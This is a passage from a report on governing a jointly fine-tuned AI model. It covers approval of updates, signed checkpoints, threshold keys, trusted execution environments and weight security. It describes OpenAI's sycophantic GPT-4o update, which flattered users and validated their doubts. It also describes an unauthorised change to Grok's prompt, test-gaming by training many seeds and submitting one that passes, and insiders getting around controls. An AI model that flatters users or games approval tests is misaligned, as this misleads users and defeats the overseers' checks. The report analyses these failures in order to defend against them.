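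DESCA's payment rules distribute a grant, whereas a private consortium has to collect contributions from its members. Valuing D's data against A's hardware is hard, and it becomes harder once the members know which data helped. Barbereau and colleagues also expect early participants to argue that latecomers deserve a smaller reward, because each new participant adds less to the model's accuracy. The members can limit these disputes by agreeing on a valuation method before the first round.

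Cost shares also limit how much one member can recover from another. DESCA caps each partner's total liability to the others at once or twice its share of project costs. If training costs 100 million euros and D's share is 15 million, D would owe at most 15 or 30 million, even if its careless update ruined the whole run. The cap does not apply to deliberate harm or gross negligence. It binds only the partners, so what an injured outsider can claim depends on the law.

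For material marked confidential, the confidentiality clause lasts until five years after the funder's final payment and requires the recipient to return or destroy the material on request, as far as practically possible. But even if the others delete a document at C's request, every copy of the checkpoint still contains any part the model has memorised. The agreement should therefore treat all updates and checkpoints as confidential, marked or not, for as long as anyone uses them, and forbid members from extracting one another's training data.

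DESCA relies on public bodies for inspections. A partner that brings in a subcontractor must ensure that the funder, the European Court of Auditors and the EU's anti-fraud office can exercise their rights over that subcontractor. A private consortium has no such bodies to inspect it, so its members have to grant one another access to training records or appoint an outside auditor to inspect records that competing members may not see.

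### Default and departure

DESCA separates partners that break the agreement from those that leave with consent. A breach has a set procedure:

1. The assembly identifies the breach, and the coordinator sends formal notice. If the coordinator is at fault, another partner sends it.
2. The partner has 30 days to put things right.
3. If the breach is substantial and the partner has not remedied it, or cannot, the assembly may declare the partner in default and end its participation.

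A partner in default loses its vote. If the assembly expels it, its right to use the others' results ends when it receives formal notice. A partner that leaves voluntarily and with the others' consent keeps its rights to results produced up to the day it leaves. In either case, the departing partner must continue to give the remaining partners access to its own work.

For weights, this means that if C leaves by consent after round 30, it may keep checkpoint 30 but receives nothing from round 31 onwards. The others keep C's contribution, which they could not cleanly remove anyway.

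An expelled member may already have the weights on its own machines, and ending its right to use them does not delete its copy. Cryptography can require several members to unlock the weights together, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has already unlocked.

C's right to checkpoint 30 may also be worth little without rights to A's base model, which is part of the same file. DESCA grants access to background, such as A's base model, for exploitation on "fair and reasonable" conditions, but it doesn't set a price. C should have that price in writing before it contributes anything.

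C needs the others' consent to leave on good terms. A member that wants to leave because it distrusts the steward is the least likely to get that consent. Protected exit would let any member leave after a notice period, whether or not the others approve, with agreed rights to the last checkpoint.

### A strong steward or strong vetoes?

The members could give A wide powers and rely on it to use them well. If an update makes the model reveal passwords, A can withdraw it within hours, while an assembly of the members may need a month. Customers and regulators would also know whom to call, whereas if four members approve everything together, each can blame the other three.

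Defenders of vetoes can accept all this and still object that A does not need control over the model's future to act quickly in an emergency. A could be allowed to halt training or restore an earlier checkpoint, pending a vote, but not to change the forbidden uses or sell access.

They argue that the smaller members cannot take back what they contribute. Once D's data have shaped the model, D has lost most of its bargaining power, and A can favour its own business through small technical choices that are hard to challenge. Tapestry's principle against capture addresses the same fear. DESCA lets a partner veto a decision if it can show that the decision would severely affect its work, costs, liabilities, intellectual property or "other legitimate interests". Protected exit also lets a member credibly threaten to leave.

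Supporters of a strong steward would answer that "legitimate interests" can cover almost anything. A member could block a useful update because it helps a rival. Under DESCA, the partners are meant to resolve a veto among themselves and, if they fail, go to mediation and then to arbitration or a court. Protected exit could also let a competitor join, wait for a good checkpoint and leave with it, putting another copy of a powerful model beyond the group's control.

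Splitting the powers meets most of these objections. The steward can act alone when the others can later reverse the action, such as a temporary halt. Releasing the weights is irreversible, so it should require a vote. The members can limit vetoes to listed subjects, with a deadline and written reasons. Exit is harder because a copy of the model that protects C from A may endanger everyone else. If the model has dangerous capabilities, an independent custodian could run the last checkpoint for a departing member without handing over the file. C would then depend on the custodian instead of on A, which helps only if A does not control the custodian.

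### Sending a technical question to experts

Some disputes depend on a technical fact, such as whether B's update failed an agreed safety test. Mediators, arbitrators and judges can deal with these, but under DESCA's main options mediation alone may last 60 days. Many commercial contracts instead use expert determination, in which the parties name a specialist or panel to answer a defined question and agree in advance to accept the answer.

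OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a version of this for frontier models, although their contract covers licences and revenue rather than joint fine-tuning. Since 2019, their partnership had provided that reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) would reduce Microsoft's rights. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) points out that this description is too vague to trigger a contract, and cites press reports that a 2023 agreement instead required systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

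OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it might do so prematurely, according to Fortune (2025). The companies changed this in October 2025. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify the declaration, as OpenAI (2025) announced. A great deal depended on the panel's answer:

- OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue until the panel verified AGI.
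- Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would end on verification or in 2030, whichever came first.
- Its rights to models and products would run through 2032 regardless, including models developed after AGI.

The announcement does not name the panel's members, explain who would appoint them, or set out the test they would apply.

In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) reported that revenue-share payments now run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence through 2032 is no longer exclusive. Willison read this as the end of the AGI clause, and *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (The Irish Times, 2026) also reported that the companies had scrapped it. The article quotes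 a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

The arrangement lasted six months. It suggests that two well-advised companies preferred fixed dates to a large payment that depended on a disputed concept. It offers no evidence that experts decide such questions badly, because neither company has reported that the panel ever ruled on anything.

A fine-tuning consortium can make its experts' job easier by asking them a specific, testable question. A panel can determine in days whether a checkpoint refused at least 95 per cent of the prompts in the agreed test, while asking it whether the model is safe would reproduce the AGI problem. The agreement would still have to specify who appoints the panel, what records it may see, how long it has, and whether the steward may use the disputed checkpoint in the meantime.

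## Which changes are authorised, and how is an update approved?

The consortium agreement gives the members votes, but they also need to know exactly what each vote allows. Suppose the four members agree that B may "improve the model's handling of contracts". B could take that as permission to train on any contracts it can find, for as long as it likes, even if this changes the model's answers on other subjects.

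A safer approval specifies who may make the change, which checkpoint it starts from, which data and method it uses, what limits apply to the model's behaviour, and when the permission ends. A change that departs from any of these terms is unauthorised, even if it improves the model. B's approval might look like this.

| Element | What the members approve |
|---|---|
| Who | B's contracts team trains the update and A merges it |
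| Starting point | Checkpoint 40, identified by its hash |
| Data and method | Version 3 of B's contract collection, a low-rank adapter and the training script on file |
| Behavioural limits | The model finds at least 90 per cent of payment terms in the test contracts, loses no more than one point on the general tests and refuses at least 95 per cent of the agreed harmful prompts |
| End date | 30 June, or the day checkpoint 41 becomes official if that comes sooner |

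A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing even one weight produces a different code, so the members can check that B started from the right copy. The end date keeps B from relying on an old permission after the tests or B's rights to the data have changed.

### Changes that test the definition

Some changes alter the answers users get without changing the model's weights. One example is a change to the system prompt, the written instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. On 14 May 2025 someone changed the system prompt used on the social network X by Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as business software.

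xAI called the change unauthorised and said that it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts, according to the statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not identify the person responsible or explain how the change had got through. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

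xAI has since posted the prompts, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). That lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, provided the published text is the one in use, but they may see it only after it has reached users. A consortium's approval rule should therefore cover the system prompt of any service that A runs for everyone. Members can write prompts for their own products without a vote, as long as they respect the forbidden uses and the behavioural limits.

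Adding, loosening or removing a safety filter, a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers, should also need approval. The members may want to exempt new filters because they seem only to make the model more cautious, but a filter against questions about poisons could also stop a pharmacist from checking a dangerous dose. The tests should count wrongly blocked requests as well as harmful ones that get through.

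A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order in which the program reads the examples. If B repeats its run with another seed, the same data and script produce different weights. Permission to train can cover several seeds, but permission to merge should name one weights file, because the test results apply only to that file.

B could also get a poor update approved by training it repeatedly and submitting a copy that passes the tests. Suppose each copy has a 10 per cent chance of passing by luck. If B trains the update with 20 seeds, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one copy passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. The members can guard against this by having B declare the number of runs in advance and report every result. A reviewer should then test the chosen copy on questions that were not used to choose it.

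An update may also change behaviour outside its stated purpose. Suppose B's model finds payment terms well and passes every listed test, but is also more likely to draft threatening letters to debtors. B could argue that it kept to the agreed limits. To prevent this, the approval can require a new review if the update causes any marked change outside its purpose, such as a shift of more than two points in any category of the general tests. This should apply to welcome changes too, since the members did not consider them when they gave permission. The rule works only for effects that someone notices, so the tests have to cover much more than contracts.

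Some limits should apply to every update and every derivative. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes one for localised versions of the company's consumer products. Under the 2025 text, adapting ChatGPT to a particular country may change guidelines, the lowest-ranked rules, but may not override any higher-ranked rule except to comply with the law.

That exception would need more thought in a consortium. If D's government demanded a change, D could make it in its own derivative, but the other members should not have to accept it in the shared model.

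### From proposal to release

B's update could go through nine steps, with a different reason for stopping it at each.

| Step | What happens | What may stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | B sets out the five elements and explains why the change requires training | The description is too vague to test, or the change serves a forbidden use |
| Data clearance | A reviewer outside B's training team checks the data's origin, licence and personal information | B lacks the right to use some of the data |
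| Isolated training | B trains a copy that has no users and cannot overwrite the official one | B departs from the data or script on file |
| Tests | B runs the tests named in the proposal | The copy misses a pass mark |
| Independent review | C's engineers or an outside firm repeat the main tests and try the model freely | They cannot reproduce B's scores, or they find a new problem |
| Vote | The members vote on one file, identified by its hash | Too few members agree |
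| Merge | A adds the update to the official copy and repeats the tests | The merged model fails, even though B's copy passed |
| Limited release | A small share of users receives the new checkpoint | Complaints or incidents exceed an agreed number |
| Full release | Everyone receives it, while A keeps the previous checkpoint ready | A later fault leads to a rollback |

The members should fix the pass marks at the proposal stage. Otherwise B might ask for a lower mark after a disappointing result, or a rival might demand a higher one. Voting after the tests lets the members judge actual results, but by then B may have used weeks of computing time on an update the others never wanted. An early, non-binding vote on the proposal would reduce that risk. The members can leave routine votes to a committee.

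A's own updates need the same treatment. A normally performs the merge and the tests that follow it, so another member should repeat those tests when A proposes the change.

### The GPT-4o update

The joint projects described earlier have not reported a complete sequence like this, but OpenAI uses many of the same steps for its own models. In April 2025 those steps failed to stop a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

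OpenAI's engineers often test small training changes separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate the result. In this case, each change had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A consortium could have the same problem if it merged B's and C's updates after testing them only separately.

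The combined model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and a small group of users liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality can block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement.

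That policy is harder to use among competitors. If C could stop B's updates by saying that they felt wrong, it might stop all of them. A written doubt could instead pause the update for ten days while the reviewers design a test for the suspected problem. B might complain that the others had added a requirement after the fact, so voters should consider the new result, but a failed test shouldn't automatically block the update. With such a pause, OpenAI's testers could have asked for a sycophancy test before the launch.

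A delayed release would harm some members more than others. If A had already promised the new version to its customers, it would have more reason than D to explain away a failed test. The agreement can reduce that pressure by making a failed safety test block the release automatically unless the members vote to override the result.

### Emergency changes

When a released model is doing harm, the members cannot wait to complete nine steps. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on a Friday and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took around 24 hours.

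A's emergency power to halt training or restore an earlier checkpoint could extend to switching off the service or blocking a category of requests, since these steps only restrict the model. A might also add a temporary instruction to the system prompt, though this is riskier because the new text is untested. A should not merge newly trained weights, which could introduce another fault.

A would then tell the other members within hours what it had done and why, and a committee would decide within, say, 14 days whether to ratify the measure. If the committee refuses, A has to undo the measure, but it need not be in breach if it had reasonable evidence of danger. However, if A used the emergency route for an ordinary change, it made an unauthorised modification.

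The agreement also needs a rule for when the committee does not decide in time. Letting the measure expire might limit A's power, but it could also put the faulty model back into service. A safer default is to return to the last approved checkpoint without the known fault. This may remove updates from C and D that A merged after that checkpoint, so C and D have a reason to insist on a prompt decision.

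### Approval in advance

Nine steps are a lot for a change B wants to repeat every quarter. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lets manufacturers get such changes approved in advance. Normally a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a significant change to a device's software, but it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes it describes without applying again.

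Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022. Detailed guidance followed in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), under which a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and its expected effect on performance. It also states how often the change will happen, whether software will make it automatically, and whether every device will receive the same version.
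- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). It keeps the three parts. The guidance makes recommendations, though the law behind it is binding.

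Under the 2024 text, a plan might cover retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, or accepting images from another make of scanner. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, each tied to a particular evaluation. A plan cannot change the device's intended use, and it cannot cover most changes to the conditions or patients for which the device is indicated. According to the FDA Group, a consultancy, fixes for safety problems and recalls generally do not qualify either, so an emergency procedure is still needed alongside advance approval.

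A manufacturer does not have to make the changes in its plan, but it cannot release retrained software under the plan if the software misses a pass mark. Releasing it anyway generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which can lead to seizure or a court order. The manufacturer also cannot lower the pass mark without approval, because changing the plan generally requires a new authorisation.

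The consortium's members could give B permission for a year to refresh its contract data each quarter, using the same script, tests and limits. The approval would then refer to whichever checkpoint was official at the start of the quarter, instead of naming checkpoint 40.

That change lets small losses add up. Suppose each refresh lowers the model's score on the general tests by 0.8 points. Each refresh passes the one-point limit when the members compare it with the previous one, but after four refreshes the score has fallen by 3.2 points.

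The members could adapt a remedy from an FDA rule. A manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If that older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare its new device with the version that existed before any changes were made under the plan. The members could likewise compare every refresh with the last checkpoint that went through all nine steps. The second refresh would then fail because it would show a loss of 1.6 points.

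### Does advance approval suit a general-purpose model?

The FDA's method works best for a device with a narrow purpose. If software marks suspicious spots on skin, the manufacturer can count how many cancers it finds and how many harmless moles it flags. A general-purpose model has too many uses for any list of tests to cover, and retraining it on one subject, such as contracts, may affect its answers on others, such as medicine or computer code.

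The FDA has not yet decided how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. On 18 August, it asked for comments through a discussion paper that sets no policy (FDA, 2026). The agency observes that such a device may accept open-ended questions, give varying answers, and change when its prompts, guardrails or underlying model change. These features make it harder to confine the device to an intended use, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026).

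One idea in the FDA's discussion paper is to retest a changed device on the capabilities it had to demonstrate before authorisation, which could be arranged through a change control plan. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* notes that the agency also asks separately about updates to models from outside suppliers. B, C and D would face the same problem if A supplied new base models.

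In September 2026, MedTech Dive reported that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA's record with these plans does not yet show that they can control a language model of any size. A consortium could still use advance approval for narrow updates that it repeats often, if it reruns the general tests every time. New abilities, new reward signals and changes to what the model refuses should go through the full procedure.

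### Should the members leave the weights alone?

Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, opposes all weight updates for AI agents that process credit applications. Bank supervisors expect every change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to reverse it. A new instruction meets these expectations easily, because anyone can see which words changed. A weight update alters many numbers together and cannot be split into named changes. Akhtyamov would therefore keep the weights fixed and let the system modify only its "harness", which consists of the agents' instructions, their rules for using software tools and the building blocks of their tasks.

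Akhtyamov tested part of this design in a simulation of alerts about bank customers. When the rule for flagging a customer changed, such as when an ownership threshold rose from 25 to 40 per cent, a program proposed edits to the harness. A gate admitted an edit only if it significantly reduced the type of error in question and made no more than 0.5 per cent of previously correct answers wrong. Over 90 runs, the gate admitted 144 of 7,449 proposed edits, and none of those 144 increased errors on a second set of past cases.

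Akhtyamov then replaced the gate with a simpler check that accepted any edit with fewer visible errors in recent cases. This check admitted 550 edits, 309 of them harmful. In 49 of the 90 runs, the system ended up missing more than 10 per cent of the customers it should have flagged. The simulated analysts reviewed every alert but only 5 per cent of the customers the system cleared, so it could appear to improve by raising fewer alerts. Members who judged a safety filter only by users' complaints about blocked requests could make the same mistake.

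The gate also rejected good changes when its test cases still had answers from the old rule. It turned down all 8,490 proposals, including 470 that made exactly the right change. If the members change a rule about the model's behaviour, they have to update the tests before they judge anyone's attempt to follow the new rule.

The simulation used synthetic customers, a fixed rule in place of the agent and a random search to propose edits, with no language model involved. Akhtyamov acknowledges that finding no harmful edits on the second set is weak evidence, because both sets came from the same stream of cases. The simulation supports careful testing before a change goes live, but it did not compare harness edits with weight updates.

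Supporters of weight updates can reply that most of what a supervisor wants comes from the procedure for making a change. B's update has a stated cause, test results, an approving vote and an earlier checkpoint to return to. The FDA already authorises retraining in advance without expecting anyone to read the weights, although it does so only for devices with much narrower purposes.

Readable instructions need testing too. One edit in the simulation told the system to stop treating an official designation as a reason to flag a customer. It removed 287 false alarms but would have made 864 of 6,696 correct answers wrong. A reader might have guessed that the edit was risky, but measuring the damage took a test. Still, the Grok case partly supports Akhtyamov's argument. The new prompt told the chatbot to give a specific answer on a political topic. A reviewer who read that instruction would probably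 have questioned it, but nobody could spot the same instruction by reading a weight update.

Akhtyamov keeps the weights fixed and accepts that the system therefore cannot learn anything its instructions and building blocks cannot express. That limit may be reasonable for a lender that needs to follow a new rule. For a consortium, it would remove much of the reason to work together, since members such as D bring private data that they want the model to learn from. Instructions could not replace the thousands of protein structures that the five drug companies used, for example.

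The members can still take the objection seriously when they consider a proposal. If a new instruction would be enough, they should prefer it, because they can read it and withdraw it within minutes. If the change requires training, B should limit the update to one purpose. If an update teaches the model contract terms and also changes its tone, the other members have to accept or refuse both together.

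## How can access controls enforce an approval?

Suppose the members vote against B's update, but an administrator at A copies it into the official model anyway. Customers then use a model that the members rejected, and C and D may never find out. xAI's review process for Grok's system prompt failed in the same way. A vote can't keep out a rejected update if one person can replace the weights, so the members need a system that loads a checkpoint only with proof that they approved it.

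### Six permissions

"Access to the model" covers at least six permissions, which the members can assign separately.

| Permission | Who holds it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Read the weights | Named engineers at A, B, C and D | A second person approves each request, and access expires |
| Propose an update | Each member, for its own work | The member signs the proposal |
| Start training | The member that made the proposal | Data clearance is complete, and the run cannot overwrite the official copy |
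| Merge | A | Three members have approved the update |
| Release | A | Three members have approved the merged checkpoint |
| Change the rules | All four members together | Three are enough to replace a stolen key |

Permission to read the model's weights is the hardest to take back, because anyone who can read them can copy them. Google DeepMind (2025) warns that a person with access to the weights can remove most safeguards.

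Most of the members' staff never need the file because they can send requests to the running model, but that access needs limits too. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling firms that worked for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights. In a consortium of four organisations, any member's contractors could give an attacker a way in.

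Permission to change the rules overrides the other five permissions. If A can edit the list of people who may approve a merge, it can add three accounts of its own and approve any merge.

Starting a training run should also need the consent of the site where it runs. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Cansiz and colleagues, 2025) describes tools that already enforce this. In Fed-BioMed, a system for medical research, a hospital has to approve a training procedure before its machines will run it. Apheris lets the owner of a dataset specify who may run which computations on it, and within what settings. Several contributors to the blueprint work for organisations, including Apheris, that make such tools.

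### Signing a checkpoint

A digital signature lets a program check who approved a file. Each member keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. To approve a file, a member's computer uses the private key and the file's hash to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the member's private key produced the signature, but cannot use the public key to forge another. The signature no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

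A program can require approval from three of the four members by collecting three separate signatures and checking each against the list of members' public keys. It can also show who approved, which the members will want in their audit trail.

A threshold signature hides which members signed. The consortium has one public key, and the matching private key exists only as four shares, one for each member. Any three members can produce a signature by each computing a part from their own share and then combining the parts.

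A small example shows how three shares can be enough when two are not. The secret is 7, which is the value of the formula 7 + 2x + x² at x = 0. A, B, C and D receive the values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 10, 15, 22 and 31. If A, B and C compare their numbers, they see gaps of 5 and 7. The gaps grow by 2, so the gap before them must be 3, and the secret is 10 − 3 = 7. A and B alone have only one gap, so they cannot tell how fast the gaps grow and cannot work back to the secret. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock. In threshold signing, the members never reconstruct the secret, even when they sign.

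Separate signatures suit the members' own decisions, because members want to know who agreed. A threshold signature is convenient for outsiders, who need only one public key to check it. That key can stay the same when D leaves, because the remaining members can issue themselves new shares. They must delete their old shares so that D's share becomes useless.

### One merge, from vote to service

Suppose B wants to add its contract update to checkpoint 40.

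1. B submits the update with a signed statement that gives the update's hash and the hash of checkpoint 40.
2. A, B and C vote in favour, and D votes against. The three each sign an approval that names both hashes and an end date.
3. A's merge program checks the three signatures and the date, then adds the update to checkpoint 40 to make checkpoint 41.
4. C repeats the addition on its own copy and compares the hashes. It also repeats the main tests.
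5. A, B and C sign a release list, which contains a version number and the hashes of checkpoint 41, the system prompt and the safety filters.
6. The serving system, the software that loads the model and answers users, calculates the hashes itself. It starts the new version only if they match the list and three signatures are valid.

The second round of signatures matters because the merged checkpoint is a new file. If the members signed only B's update, A could add something else during the merge. C can check the merge by repeating it, but only if A and C use the same merge program and round numbers the same way, and C has all the updates that went into it. Secure aggregation would prevent this check because it hides individual updates.

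If A's administrator replaces checkpoint 41 with another file, the hashes will not match and the serving system will not load it. But the administrator could put back checkpoint 35, which has a known fault but still has three valid signatures. To prevent this, the system can check the version number and refuse anything older than the current release. A still needs its emergency power to restore an earlier checkpoint, so each release list can name the older versions that A may load on its own.

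### How many signatures should a release need?

A higher threshold makes life harder for an attacker and for the members. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance that an attacker gains control of its signing key during a given year. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker controls at least three of the four is

4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent.

The first term is the probability that exactly three of the four keys are compromised, which can happen in four ways, and the second is the probability that all four keys are compromised. The same method gives the probability that enough honest members can sign if each is reachable 95 per cent of the time.

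| Signatures needed | Attacker has enough keys | Enough members are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 18.5% | 99.999% |
| 2 of 4 | 1.4% | 99.95% |
| 3 of 4 | 0.05% | 98.6% |
| 4 of 4 | 0.0006% | 81.5% |

Requiring three signatures instead of two cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of about 29 and lowers availability by little more than one percentage point. Requiring all four cuts the risk much further, but nearly one attempt in five would have to wait for an absent member. That delay may be acceptable for a change to the rules, which can wait a week, but would be a nuisance for a monthly release. The figures exclude members that are present but refuse to sign, which is a matter of voting power.

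The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes failures at different members are independent. The members may all use the same signing software, or log in through the same cloud company. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one shared flaw exposes every key, the attacker's overall chance rises from 0.05 to about 1.05 per cent, roughly 22 times as high. Outages can also coincide, since four members that depend on one cloud region will all be unreachable when it fails.

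Honest signers can also share a mistake. If all four read the hash from a web page that A runs, an intruder who alters the page can get valid signatures on the wrong file without stealing any keys. Members reduce these risks by using different signing devices and cloud providers, and by calculating the hash on their own machines.

### Protecting the check from the steward

A's administrators run the serving system, so they could edit the program to remove the signature check. Encrypting the weights on disk does not prevent this. As OpenAI points out, somebody has to decrypt and deploy the weights before anyone can use them, which exposes the weights to whoever controls the infrastructure.

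A trusted execution environment reduces that exposure. It is a protected area of a processor whose contents even the machine's administrator should be unable to read or change. The processor can also produce an attestation, a statement of which program is running inside, signed with a key that can be traced to the hardware maker. The members can make release of the decryption key depend on that statement.

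1. The members encrypt checkpoint 41 and place the decryption key in a key service that A does not control alone.
2. A starts the serving program inside the protected area. The processor calculates the program's hash and signs it.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of programs that the members have approved.
4. If they match, the service sends the key through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area, where the program decrypts the weights.

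If A removes the signature check, the program's hash changes, so the program does not receive the key. For a frontier model, the protection must also cover the many graphics processors that share the work, and the connections between them.

The approved list must cover more than the program's name. Kassem and colleagues would require the attestation to show that nobody can log in remotely, that the environment accepts no incoming connections, and that it runs a specific, checkable program. Otherwise A could run the approved program and still take the weights out.

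Their blueprint separates the decision to grant access from its enforcement. A "policy engine" checks the evidence, which may include signatures, a payment receipt or an attestation, and issues a digital permit. A "guardian" around the data or model checks only the permit, so the owner can change the policy without altering every guardian. The blueprint is for AI in general and includes no test on a frontier model. They acknowledge that if one organisation runs the policy engine, everyone has to trust that organisation. They suggest spreading the engine across a shared ledger and running its rules inside trusted execution environments.

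### Votes that the system carries out

Open-source software from Microsoft already combines these parts, though its designers did not build it specifically for AI. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) describes this software, known as CCF, which is for organisations that share a service without fully trusting one another or the company that runs the machines. One of the paper's examples is a banking service governed by several financial institutions. Microsoft uses CCF in its own products, such as Azure Confidential Ledger.

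The members of a CCF service write their voting rules as a program called the constitution. It lists the actions that members can propose, such as adding a member or allowing new software. One function, `resolve`, checks whether a proposal has passed, and another, `apply`, carries it out. By default, a proposal needs votes from more than half of the members. Microsoft's documentation page *Governance* gives the example of four equal members, three of whom must vote in favour.

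Suppose A wants to install a new version of the service's software. It submits a signed proposal to add the new program's hash to the list of approved code. A, B and C each sign a ballot in favour. After the third vote, the constitution accepts the proposal and CCF updates the list. A machine with the new program can now join the service, and it receives the secret keys once CCF has verified its attestation. If A had installed the program on any machines before the vote, they would not have received the keys.

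A ballot can include conditions. For example, C might vote yes only if CCF's records show that a particular test has passed. According to Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, CCF reruns every ballot on a proposal against the current records each time a new vote arrives, so C's vote can change before the proposal passes. CCF keeps proposals and votes in readable form, with the members' signatures.

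The four members could write a custom action that adds checkpoint 41 to a list of releasable models. CCF would hold the list and the decryption keys. The weights, which are far larger than a bank transfer, would stay encrypted in ordinary storage.

The organisations should read the default constitution carefully before using it. It applies the same majority rule to every action, including changes to the constitution, so A, B and C could vote to give A sole control over releases. If the contract requires D's consent to such a change, the constitution must require it too. Howard and colleagues note that a constitution can set different thresholds for different actions, give some members a veto, or let the operator replace machines without a vote.

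CCF also has a procedure for restarting after most of its machines fail. An agreed number of members submit their shares of a recovery key, and CCF reconstructs the key inside a trusted execution environment. The restarted service has a new identity, so users can tell that a recovery took place. It may have lost the latest entries, so if the members had just withdrawn a dangerous checkpoint, they would need to confirm that the withdrawal was still recorded.

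The design assumes that the operators do not deliberately shut the service down. If A owns all the machines, CCF can stop A from releasing an unapproved model but cannot make A release an approved one. The members can reduce A's control by running machines at several sites.

### Weight security at the frontier developers

Frontier developers have published controls for their most capable models, but each company operates them alone. Anthropic argued in July 2023 that "two-party control" was necessary to secure advanced AI systems. In May 2025, when it introduced stronger protections known as ASL-3, it reported that it had automated this control for access to model weights. Employees must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Their permission then expires automatically. Engineers must also sign changes to the code repositories that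 hold model weights and security software, and some changes need additional reviewers.

A consortium can copy this, but the second person should work for a different member, at least for changes to the official copy, because two employees of the same member may report to the same manager.

Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Because the weights are so large, a limit can slow a theft enough to give security staff time to notice. Copying a two-terabyte file at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days. Anthropic called its limits preliminary. Such limits would be awkward for members that exchange full sets of weights, because an ordinary training round would look much like a theft. The members could allow large transfers only to one another's approved machines, or exchange adapters instead.

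Anthropic's February 2026 risk report excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 is designed to withstand, an exclusion that matters more for a consortium than for a single company. The report defines them as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Nearly every engineer who trains the shared model for A, B, C or D would fit that definition. The report also excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

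In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a widely used scale of five security levels for model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 5 should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly Level 3, which should stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. That estimate looks generous, because Anthropic excludes many insiders from the threats it aims to stop. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework recommends "Security Level 2+" against misuse. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this as RAND's Level 2 with added measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Members that use such a scale should compare the protections at every site, because a thief can take the same weights from the weakest one.

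Developers tightened their controls further in 2026, as their models became better at finding security flaws. In August, OpenAI announced stronger encryption and protection for weights, and paused internal work on its Astra model that did not meet the new requirements. It described the cost and delay to its research as great. By then it had also paused some research systems altogether. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and had set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A consortium should also include automated accounts when it counts who has access, since an AI agent that can overwrite a checkpoint has the same power as an administrator.

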